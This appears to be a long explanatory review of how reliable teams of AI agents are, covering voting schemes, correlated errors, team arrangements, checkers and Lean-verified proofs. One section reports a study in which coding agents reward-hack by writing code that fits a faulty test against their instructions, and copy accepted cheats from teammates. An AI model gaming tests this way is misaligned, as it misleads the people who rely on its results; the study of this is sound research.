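At p = 0.99, the odds that a single vote is correct are 99 to 1. Without voting, the chance of getting through the puzzle is 0.99 to the power 1,048,575, which is less than 1 in 10^4,500. With k = 3, about one step in 970,000 fails. The puzzle has slightly more steps than that, so the chance of finishing is about 34%. With k = 4, about one step in 96 million fails, and the chance of finishing is about 99%.

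| Lead required (k) | Finishes if each vote is 90% right | 99% right | 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | almost never | almost never | almost never |
| 2 | almost never | almost never | 35% |
| 3 | almost never | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | almost never | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 14% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

GPT-4.1 mini was wrong much less than 1% of the time, so a lead of three was enough to reach the team's target of a 95% chance of success.

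Longer tasks need surprisingly little extra voting. At p = 0.99, raising k by one makes failures 99 times rarer, so k = 5 gives the same 99% chance over a task of about 104 million steps. In general, finishing s steps with probability t requires a k of at least about

ln(s / (−ln t)) / ln(p/(1−p)),

which grows with the logarithm of s. In the legend behind the puzzle, monks are moving 64 disks, which takes about 18 quintillion moves. A lead of eleven would be enough for them.

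Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. For p = 0.99 and k = 4, that is 4.1 votes per move, or about 4.3 million calls for the 20-disk puzzle, plus replacements for discarded replies. Because k grows with ln s, the total number of calls grows as s × ln s. The votes on one move can run at the same time, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to s.

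These savings disappear if each call has to produce many moves. With 1,000 moves per call and 99% accuracy on each move, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct. The software would have to collect an enormous number of replies before enough of them matched. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

### What the puzzle made easy

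A few lines of ordinary code can play Towers of Hanoi perfectly. Brooker (2025) raised this objection in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, three months before MAKER appeared. He argued that it matters more whether systems *built with* language models can play such games, and that they had been able to for several generations of models, since a model can write the program. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to test long execution and did not need the solution. That is fair, but it makes the run evidence about voting, with little bearing on how to solve such puzzles. Even a checker would beat voting on Towers of Hanoi. If the model gets each move right with probability p = 0.99, a program that tested each move against the procedure and asked again after an error would need about 1.01 calls per move. Voting becomes interesting only where no such program exists, and there it gives a weaker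 guarantee. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classes MAKER's voting as "stochastic redundancy", in contrast to sound local checks.

The team also supplied the procedure for solving the puzzle, so the model only had to apply a rule to each position. GPT-4.1, the larger version of the same model, failed nearly all the planning tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set it, so a million correct moves are very weak evidence that GPT-4.1 mini could have planned them. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated execution from what they call insight, which they leave to future work.

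Three short lists of numbers fully describe a half-finished Towers of Hanoi, so MAKER could pass the complete position from each call to the next without losing information. In the model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), a million-step task needs both the vote's failure rate and the loss at each handover to be around one in a million or smaller. If MAKER's handovers had dropped something important once in 100,000 times, its chance of finishing would have been about 0.003%, even with perfect voting. An agent that summarises a week of correspondence for the next agent will lose important information more often than that. Where handovers lose information, one step per call may also be the wrong size. In Anchan and Sen's invented example of reconciling a ledger, the best division gave each agent four or five transactions.

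Finally, disk positions can be compared exactly, but two correct summaries of a contract will hardly ever match word for word. Some further program, probably another language model, has to check which replies mean the same thing, and its mistakes add to those of the voters.

### When the votes are wrong together

The formula assumes that the voters err independently. In Anchan and Sen's simplest model of shared mistakes, all the agents succeed or fail together on a fraction ρ of steps and err independently on the rest. If a single agent is wrong with probability ε, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below ρ × ε. Anchan and Sen derive this limit for a majority vote, but it also holds when the winning answer must lead by k votes, since agents that all give the same wrong answer will reach any required lead.

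Even rare shared errors would ruin a run of a million steps. If each agent is wrong 1% of the time, and on 1% of steps the agents' votes are linked so that all are right or all are wrong, at least one step in 10,000 will fail. That is about 105 wrong moves in the 20-disk puzzle, however many votes the software collects. At the same error rate, a 90% chance of finishing would require the votes to be linked on no more than about one step in 100,000.

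MAKER's errors were close enough to independent for voting to work. When GPT-4.1 mini went through the same 10,000 sampled moves twice, it got no move wrong both times. If errors were independent, the first two replies should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the full run. With a generous limit on reply length, this happened on many more moves, but discarding confused replies reduced the number. Meyerson and colleagues say that a few moves had much higher error rates than others "for no apparent reason", and they suggest rewording the prompt between votes if other tasks have more such moves.

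Shared mistakes are worst when the most likely answer is wrong. If p is below one half, p/(1−p) is below 1, and a larger k makes failure more likely. With p = 0.4, a single reply is wrong 60% of the time, a vote with k = 3 is wrong 77% of the time and a vote with k = 10 is wrong 98% of the time. If the wrong votes are split among several answers, the right answer can still win with less than half the votes, as long as no wrong answer is more popular. A high average accuracy doesn't help, because one step where a wrong answer is the most likely is enough to ruin the run.

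Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this in a different puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other along a row with one empty cell, and the player has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. The solution for n = 12 takes only 168 moves. As with MAKER, the prompt contained the procedure and each call made one move, and an answer needed a three-vote lead to win. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at n = 11, in 16% at n = 12 and in none at n = 13. It almost never erred on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and the vote settled on the wrong answer. It usually erred by leaving out one checker when copying a long row of identical ones. The disks in Towers of Hanoi are easier to copy because they all have different numbers.

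This is stronger evidence against voting alone than against MAKER, because Pushkin and Abbé did not include MAKER's filter for malformed replies. A row with a missing checker is one cell too short, so a filter that counted cells, much as MAKER's filter counted disks, would have rejected those replies. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that filters can catch consistent errors in general, and they have a point, because such a filter checks part of the answer, and somebody has to know the task well enough to write it.

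Their own remedy was to let the model look ahead. When the votes on a move disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the software takes its votes from these longer replies. A model that gets a move wrong when it starts from that position often gets it right when it reaches the position partway through a sequence. With this method, o4-mini solved all runs at n = 11, 56% at n = 12 and 76% at n = 13, using roughly four to five times as many tokens as plain voting. But the model looks ahead only after a disagreement, so the method misses a wrong move when the first votes agree on it. Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of votes to 70 on the largest puzzles they gave to GPT-5.2 and one other model, because this happened so often.

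Different models could vote together, which would help if they make different mistakes. In Checkers Jumping, the hard moves differed a good deal from model to model. But in a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not show which one. Copying slips may well differ between models, while all of them can make the same plausible misreading of a statute.

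### Tasks that nobody has divided up

Meyerson and colleagues claim that dividing work this finely could let AI "solve problems at the level of organizations and societies". They add that small models with narrow jobs are easier to audit and less able to collude. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's announcement, envisions millions of such agents in hospitals, factories and government, and ends with systems that "simply do not fail". Cognizant also concedes there that MAKER carried out a plan people already knew.

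Some office work meets MAKER's conditions. Reading the amount and date from a scanned invoice, for example, has one right answer, needs little context and is hard to write ordinary code for. But when a step has an exact rule and exact inputs, a company is usually better off writing a program. When nobody can state the rule, the replies may agree only because the models share a bias. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be broken into small enough steps, or would take too much computing to break down.

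They made a first attempt at finding the steps automatically. Agents split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, then kept splitting until the pieces were small enough to answer. Other agents voted on the proposed splits and the combined answers. As the number of votes rose, GPT-4.1 mini reached a perfect score on multiplying two five-digit numbers and about 95% on two six-digit numbers. This is a modest test, because the ways to divide up a multiplication are well known and surely appear in the model's training data. *MetaDecomp* (2026), a separate project, uses successful runs on related tasks to learn how to split up a new one, then revises the split as the work proceeds. It therefore needs a supply of similar tasks.

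In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a system for office work that they built at Lyzr, which sells agent software. A planner splits up jobs such as reconciling invoices or sorting customer complaints. Five small models answer each part, and software groups the answers by meaning. If the five disagree, up to thirteen vote. The researchers report 3.4 errors per million actions, using models that are each wrong 5% of the time.

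That figure is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' own analysis. They put the correlation between the errors of different model families at about 0.08. Their formula for correlated errors, which has the same floor as Anchan and Sen's, then gives 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. They argue that the system tolerates correlation well, but by this formula a rate of 3.4 per million would need a correlation below 0.0001. They also report that voting failed in their tests on tasks that were ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that none of the models had.

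## When teams of agents do better or worse than one

MAKER's agents never communicated, and ordinary software counted their votes. In most teams that companies build, the agents divide a job, exchange messages and build on each other's results. They can correct each other's mistakes this way, but also pass them on.

### Four ways to arrange a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, sorts teams by which agents exchange messages. Suppose a bank wants a report on a planned merger. In an independent team, each agent researches the merger alone, and a final step joins their findings without comparing them. In a centrally directed team, a lead agent assigns the news to one agent, the regulatory filings to a second and the effect on operations to a third, then checks and combines what they return. In a peer-to-peer team, the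 agents read and challenge each other's findings for several rounds until they agree. A mixed team has a lead agent and lets the others also exchange messages directly.

Independent agents can explore more at once, but a mistake by any of them goes into the report unchecked. A lead agent can catch the mistake, although the whole team then depends on the lead's checks. Peers can correct each other without a lead, but they need several rounds of discussion. A team that combines a lead with peer discussion gets both kinds of checking and needs the most turns to finish.

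All four give up the single agent's complete record of the work. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain this loss with a theorem called the data processing inequality. If an agent writes a message M using only a record R, then M cannot contain more information about the right answer A than R does:

I(A; M) ≤ I(A; R).

An agent that reads R and uses it fully therefore has at least as much information as one that reads only M. Real models overlook things in long records, so Tran and Kiela predict that teams catch up when a single agent uses its record badly or when the team can use more computing power. They tested this with three families of models on questions that require linking several facts. With equal computing budgets, single agents matched or beat the teams, and Tran and Kiela conclude that many of the advantages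 reported for teams come from extra computation.

Dividing a task among agents also doesn't protect against errors. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) contrasts agent teams with circuits built from unreliable components, where several copies of a component do the same job and outvote a faulty one. Agents with different subtasks can't outvote each other, so the result is right only if every subtask is. If five agents are each right 95% of the time and err independently, all five subtasks will be right 77% of the time, whereas a majority vote by the same agents on a single question would be right 99.9% of the time.

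### The Google and MIT experiment

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement of agents and a benchmark. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic researched questions on the web, analysed companies' finances, crafted objects in the game Minecraft and did office tasks. Eight of them also repaired software and ran commands on a computer. Every arrangement used the same prompts, software and reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. Members of a team shared that budget, so each got fewer turns than an agent working alone.

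| Benchmark | One agent's success rate | Change with an independent team | Change with a centrally directed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Computer commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Minecraft crafting | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office chores | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

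These changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain in financial analysis was a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the 70% loss in crafting was a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. Peer-to-peer teams did best at web research (+9.2%) and office chores (+5.6%). Across all benchmarks and arrangements, the average change was −0.3%. The best teams at financial analysis were centrally directed and built on OpenAI's models, but they still got about a fifth of the tasks wrong, so a bank would have to review every report.

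Judging from the logs, the results in finance and crafting seem to have differed so much because only the finance work was worth dividing among agents. A single agent that needed a wall made of diorite, a kind of stone, looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centrally directed team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up tokens that they needed for reasoning. The finance work did have separate lines of research (news, filings and operations), and a single agent had to follow them one after another within the same token limit.

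Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain while coordination takes as much work as before. In their regression, the benefit of more agents is 0.040 − 0.236 × b, where b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at b = 0.17, a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%.

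The threshold correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and computer commands. It fits the averages less well, since peer-to-peer teams still gained a little on office chores, where a single agent scored 62.9%, and centrally directed teams did worse than a single agent on computer commands, where the single agent scored only 34.4%. Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding. But the saturation term, with a coefficient of −0.236, did not clearly pass their strictest test. The term that did shows only that scores are higher on tasks where single agents do well.

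If the threshold is roughly right, an agent that is almost dependable enough to use without review would gain the least from joining such a team. Voting could still help, as it did in MAKER, where the model was already right more than 99% of the time. But voting takes several times as many calls, and Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed. Their independent teams also did not vote.

### What the 17-fold error growth means

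The study's most quoted result is that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centrally directed ones, relative to a single agent. The factor was 7.8 for peer-to-peer teams and 5.1 for mixed teams. Kim and colleagues estimated these factors by analysing the tokens in the agents' logs, to measure how much extra work coordination failures caused.

A single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, and independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, about 1.2 times as often. The teams could not have failed 17 times as often, because that would exceed 100%. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, which is the relevant ratio for someone deciding whether to rely on the result.

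The larger factors do not explain much of the difference in success either. Once the regression included the other measures of coordination, error growth had no significant effect (p = 0.66). Each arrangement also had the same error-growth value on all six benchmarks, so the regression could hardly separate error growth from the other differences between arrangements.

The evidence that checking helps is better. Teams whose agents checked each other, through a lead agent or through debate, had a factual error rate 22.7% lower on average than a single agent's. In finance, where agents could compare numbers, it was 31.4% lower. Teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. Misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures affected 12.4% of mixed teams, compared with 1.8% of teams coordinated only by a lead agent.

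### How far the results reach

The regression explains a little over a third of the variation in configurations it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version that used only the strength of the model, the number of available software tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the coordination measures together added very little. The regression does better at ranking, and it picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* adds that the regression does not separate the size of a task from the arrangement of the team, so it may attribute the effect of one to the other.

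The fixed budget matters most for large teams. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left for reasoning. A company can pay for a larger budget, and the team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had far more than 4,800 tokens to share.

The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all more than a year old. The software and computer benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so any single score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The teams were made up of standard models given roles through prompts, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that such teams will be replaced by agents trained to cooperate. If so, the losses from coordination could shrink a good deal.

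*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks, all using an older model, GPT-4.1. Its findings are consistent with the Google and MIT results. The single agent answered 76.7% of 3,302 questions correctly. One team, EvoAgent, reached 79.7% with about a quarter more tokens, and the other five scored between 1.7 and 8.8 points below the single agent. ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, used over four times as many tokens as the single agent. It scored 85% on following precise instructions, compared with the single agent's 63%, but 4% on competition mathematics, where the single agent scored 49%.

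Some of the loss came from agents changing right answers to wrong ones during discussion. Fu and colleagues compared the first expert's answer with ChatEval's final one on 371 school mathematics problems, and found that discussion corrected 6 wrong answers but spoiled 36 right ones. But on a harder benchmark of research tasks with files and websites, a centrally directed team scored 46.7% against a single agent's 37.6%, though each ran only once. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work, which seems sensible when results vary this much between tasks.

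### When one agent runs out of room

A model can hold only a limited number of tokens in its context, the text it works from. An agent that exceeds the limit has to compress or drop earlier material, so dividing the work among several agents may then preserve more information than it loses. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with a simulator.

Their benchmark gives a model a job that an automated process has already divided into subtasks, and a chart of which subtasks need results from which others. The model assigns the subtasks to agents and states which results to pass on and how much of each to keep. A simulator then follows the plan, without any agent doing the work, and calculates a quality score between 0 and 1. The score falls when an agent has to compress its context or does not receive a result it needs.

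| Context limit per agent (tokens) | Quality with one agent | Quality with a team |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.423 | 0.725 |
| 32,000 | 0.649 | 0.821 |
| 64,000 | 0.792 | 0.852 |
| 128,000 | 0.852 | 0.859 |

The advantage of a team almost disappears when the whole job fits into one agent's context. In the largest of the main tests, with 100 subtasks, the number of agents had almost no correlation with quality (−0.02), though in smaller jobs the correlation was between 0.47 and 0.72. Whether the plan passed on the necessary results mattered more than the number of agents at every size. In jobs with 1,000 subtasks, Claude Opus 4.8's plans left out more than half of the necessary transfers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's included all of them.

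The simulator assumes that compression lowers quality and that agents make no reasoning errors of their own, so the results in the table follow partly from these assumptions. Ren and colleagues checked the scores against real runs with six models and found a correlation of 0.82. That figure is unreliable with so few models, and leaving out one of them lowers it to 0.42.

Teams can also grow larger when no agent has to read everything. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents publish findings to a shared store and cite the ones they build on, so that the useful findings stand out. Its results kept improving as agents were added, up to 128, while other designs levelled off or got worse. The shared store also made the team less vulnerable to losing agents. When each agent had a 20% chance of dropping out, a rival system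 that sent every result through one coordinator lost more than half its score.

### Inspectors and hidden faults

Engineers use equations called constitutive models to predict how a material deforms under load. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026), one agent, the Creator, wrote such models for rubber, brain tissue and pig skin. A second agent, the Inspector, checked each proposal against nine physical constraints, for example that a deformed material cannot store negative energy, and sent back any proposal that broke one for revision. Numerical tests on a wide range of deformations then showed how many finished models were valid.

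Adding the Inspector reduced the share of invalid models from about 10% to 5% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 53% to 40% for the weaker Kimi K2.5. The Inspector did better than the critic in the Barcelona planning study, perhaps because it had the complete proposal and a list of specific constraints to check.

An engineer who relied on the Inspector alone would still receive a faulty model in one case out of twenty. In this domain, a program can screen models better by running the numerical tests on each one and rejecting those that fail, although the tests cover only a sample of deformations and so can't prove a model valid. Inspecting agents are needed most where no such tests exist, but there nobody can readily measure what share of the faults they remove.

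Teams of agents are better at repairing faults they can see. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into a chain of calculations that Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out step by step. When a software tool failed, the model always noticed and did the calculation itself. When an instruction was ambiguous, it reached the right final answer in 30% of runs. It never reached the right answer when an earlier result in its context was corrupted, when two agents had reported conflicting results or when an agent had acted too early. Retrying did not help with these hidden faults, because the second attempt started from the same bad information.

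The pattern was similar when Chen, Gu and colleagues recast the calculations as a loan application passing from an intake officer to an approval manager. On average, a hidden fault at the first step spoiled 0.9 later steps in a chain of three and 4.7 in a chain of seven. Some of that spread was inevitable because each step used the previous result. Teams whose members can consult the original documents might do better.

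### A classical planner in charge

A lead agent built on a language model can lose track of the plan, as the agents in the Barcelona study did. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues) proposes putting a classical planner in charge instead. The planner uses PDDL to work out the order of the main steps, and a language-model agent carries out each one. The agents then don't have to plan far ahead, and the planner can work without details such as every airline's timetable.

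One trial system books trips. The planner Fast Downward produces a plan, such as a flight, then a taxi, then a hotel. For each booking, an agent running on the open model Gemma4-31B looks up the options and picks one that fits the budget, which is not in the planner's PDDL files. After every booking, a monitoring program compares the result with the plan.

The system treats two types of failure differently. A Type I failure means that the agent books nothing, perhaps because it invents a booking or keeps reasoning until it hits its token limit. The system simply tries again. A Type II failure means that the agent makes a real booking that does not fit the plan, and this takes one of two forms:

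- *Contradiction.* The agent books a different item from the planned one, for instance because the planned hotel is too expensive. The system keeps the booking, records it in the PDDL file and has the planner work out the remaining steps again.
- *Impossible timing.* Two bookings clash, such as a taxi that reaches the hotel hours away from the planned check-in. The system removes the latest booking, keeps the others and plans again.

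This division fits the OrchestraBench results, in which retrying helped with visible faults but not hidden ones. But the planner's guarantee covers only the facts in the PDDL file, and a second language-model agent updates that file after each booking. If that agent records a hotel that nobody booked, the planner will produce a plan that is valid according to the file but relies on a missing booking.

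Daneshi and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration and report no success rates. Their system cannot yet undo earlier bookings when the money runs out, and removing a clashing booking is free only if the booking is refundable. They write that the trial does not begin to solve the main difficulties they identify, such as an agent that misreports the state of the world.

### When agents copy each other's cheating

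How useful a second opinion is depends on whether it is independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents behave when they can see each other's work, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed that test or report the test as faulty. It cheated if it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

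Agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid put them in teams with a shared file that listed each member's last program and marked it as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. He traced the increase to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that later saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

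Some agents copied a cheat even after it was rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the cheat was marked as accepted. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated after seeing an unmarked cheat, compared with 82% after seeing one marked as accepted.

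Vaid also linked 256 agents in networks where each saw the programs of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. He planted one cheater in each network. Without warnings, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, but in another experiment, agents that continued in the same conversation carried the cheating over to a new problem.

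The 94% is not a general rate for agents, because about four fifths of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every problem had a faulty test that only a cheat could pass. Models also differed widely. One accepted cheat in the file raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about how agents will interact at scale.

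Copying makes voting much less reliable, even if the true rate of copying is well below 94%. If five agents each cheat on 7% of problems, independently of one another, a majority will cheat on about 0.3% of problems, but at least one will cheat on about 30%. If the agents then see each other's accepted programs and try again, and 94% of the others copy the cheat, the majority will be wrong on nearly all of that 30%. The vote's error rate rises about a hundredfold, although no agent is any worse at working alone.

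MAKER avoided this because no call saw another call's reply. A team that votes on answers can also keep its agents apart until they have answered, but then it loses the corrections and shared findings that are the main reason for having a team. Better models may not remove this tradeoff. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reach near-total agreement and correct few errors, while smaller models remain more independent.

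In Vaid's experiments, the first cheats spread because a faulty test had approved them, so a better checker would address the cause. He recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes further tests that the agents cannot see. With a sound checker such as VAL, agents could copy each other freely, because the checker would reject a wrong result no matter how many of them submitted it.

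## Mathematical proofs written by teams of agents

Mathematics has a checker of this kind, and in 2026 teams of agents used it to write proofs too long for anyone to read. The clearest case so far of agents providing a solution is one of these, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to produce such a proof with human colleagues, still told Anthropic that it proves the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

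### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This checking takes so many steps that people leave it to computers. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs.

Suppose Lean's library already contains the theorem that every whole number divisible by 4 is even, and an agent wants to prove that 12 is even. The agent applies the theorem to 12 and supplies the number 3 as evidence that 4 divides 12. Lean's *kernel*, a small program that every proof has to pass, confirms that the theorem applies to whole numbers and that 4 × 3 is 12. If the agent had instead supplied evidence that 2 divides 12, which is also true, the kernel would have rejected the step because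 the theorem requires divisibility by 4.

Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or how. The agent may have guessed, and finding the proof may have taken far longer than checking it, as with plans. An author can still leave a gap with a placeholder called "sorry", or declare the conclusion an axiom, but Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on. A finished proof should assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

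The kernel can contain mistakes too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, which Lean's kernel accepted because of a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report. A separately written checker, nanoda, had also accepted the false proof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case where a second checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura replies that it took two unrelated bugs to fool both programs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs in a newer version.

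*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it accepts only consistent mathematics, provided that set theory is consistent. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so a second version in another language, Rust, guards against that. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, reports in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not yet seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Some of Vaid's agents readily exploited a faulty test, though, so it seems wise not to depend on this continuing.

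### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, a reviewer found a gap two months later, and fixing it took a year. Mathematicians expected formalising the corrected 129-page proof to take years more.

A team of dozens of Claude agents completed the project in 11 days in August 2026. The first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who directed the work, then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform his group at Columbia University had built. Prove2Me stores each theorem as an entry linked to the smaller theorems its proof needs. Any agent could split a theorem further, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to prove. An agent could also prove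 a theorem before anyone had proved the pieces below it, because the platform used only the statements of those pieces to check each proof.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. Peng occasionally set priorities, for instance by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. But the agents drew on plenty of earlier human work. They followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, built on Lean's main library, Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two other projects.

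The agents made many mistakes, including writing and approving false lemmas. Before anyone tried to prove a lemma, other agents usually checked whether it was true. On the last day, one reviewer approved a lemma after arguing a case in words, but another agent calculated the case and found a counterexample. That evening, an agent discovered that it had approved a different false lemma because it had cancelled a multiplication on the wrong side of an equation. The agents were also bad at judging difficulty. One step they had estimated at weeks of work took two hours and sixteen minutes.

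Errors like these could end up in the final result of the teams in the previous section, but here they could only waste time, because the kernel would have rejected any proof of a false lemma. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each proof had been 99.9% likely to be right and nobody had checked them, the chance that all were right would have been less than one in six trillion. Because the kernel checks each proof, the agents have to try again when one is wrong.

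When Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, an agent told the team to call it "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The caution was justified because checking proofs piece by piece can miss circular reasoning, where two theorems are each proved using the other. The team recompiled every piece outside the platform, then built the whole proof as a single project, which rules out that circularity. Nanoda also accepted the proof.

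In November, Martin and colleagues repeated the work with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One lead agent assigned parts to 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the first run's. But they started with 60 statements that outlined the proof, the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. That head start makes the rerun a poor measure of how much faster agents have become at proving the theorem from scratch, though it is still good evidence that they can organise a large job with ordinary tools.

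### The classification of finite simple groups

In October, the company Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into *simple* groups, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists every finite simple group: the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups, sixteen families of "Lie type" and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About a hundred mathematicians proved that the list is complete, in roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles.

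Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started from a blueprint based on 139 books and papers, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the system divided the blueprint's 108 milestones into about 380 smaller tasks. The project credits 31 people, eight of them for mathematics, so it relied more heavily on people than the Fermat run did.

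The work also exposed errors in the published proofs. Most were misprints, wrong table entries or missing conditions, but 34 were serious enough for Axiom to call them noteworthy. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results that mathematicians use to show that the list is complete. Its 1986 proof depended on a false assertion, to which Axiom found counterexamples. Cook (2026) stresses in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true and only the argument was flawed. Axiom and two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, repaired the argument by proving a new theorem.

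Experts had relied on that argument for forty years, and human referees had missed its flaw. This counts against objecting to a computer-checked proof because no human has refereed it.

### New theorems

In both projects, people had already found most of the argument, but the same method also works when nobody has. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions. This algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, no method can compute the permanent of a matrix using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size. The permanent is defined like the determinant, but without the minus signs.

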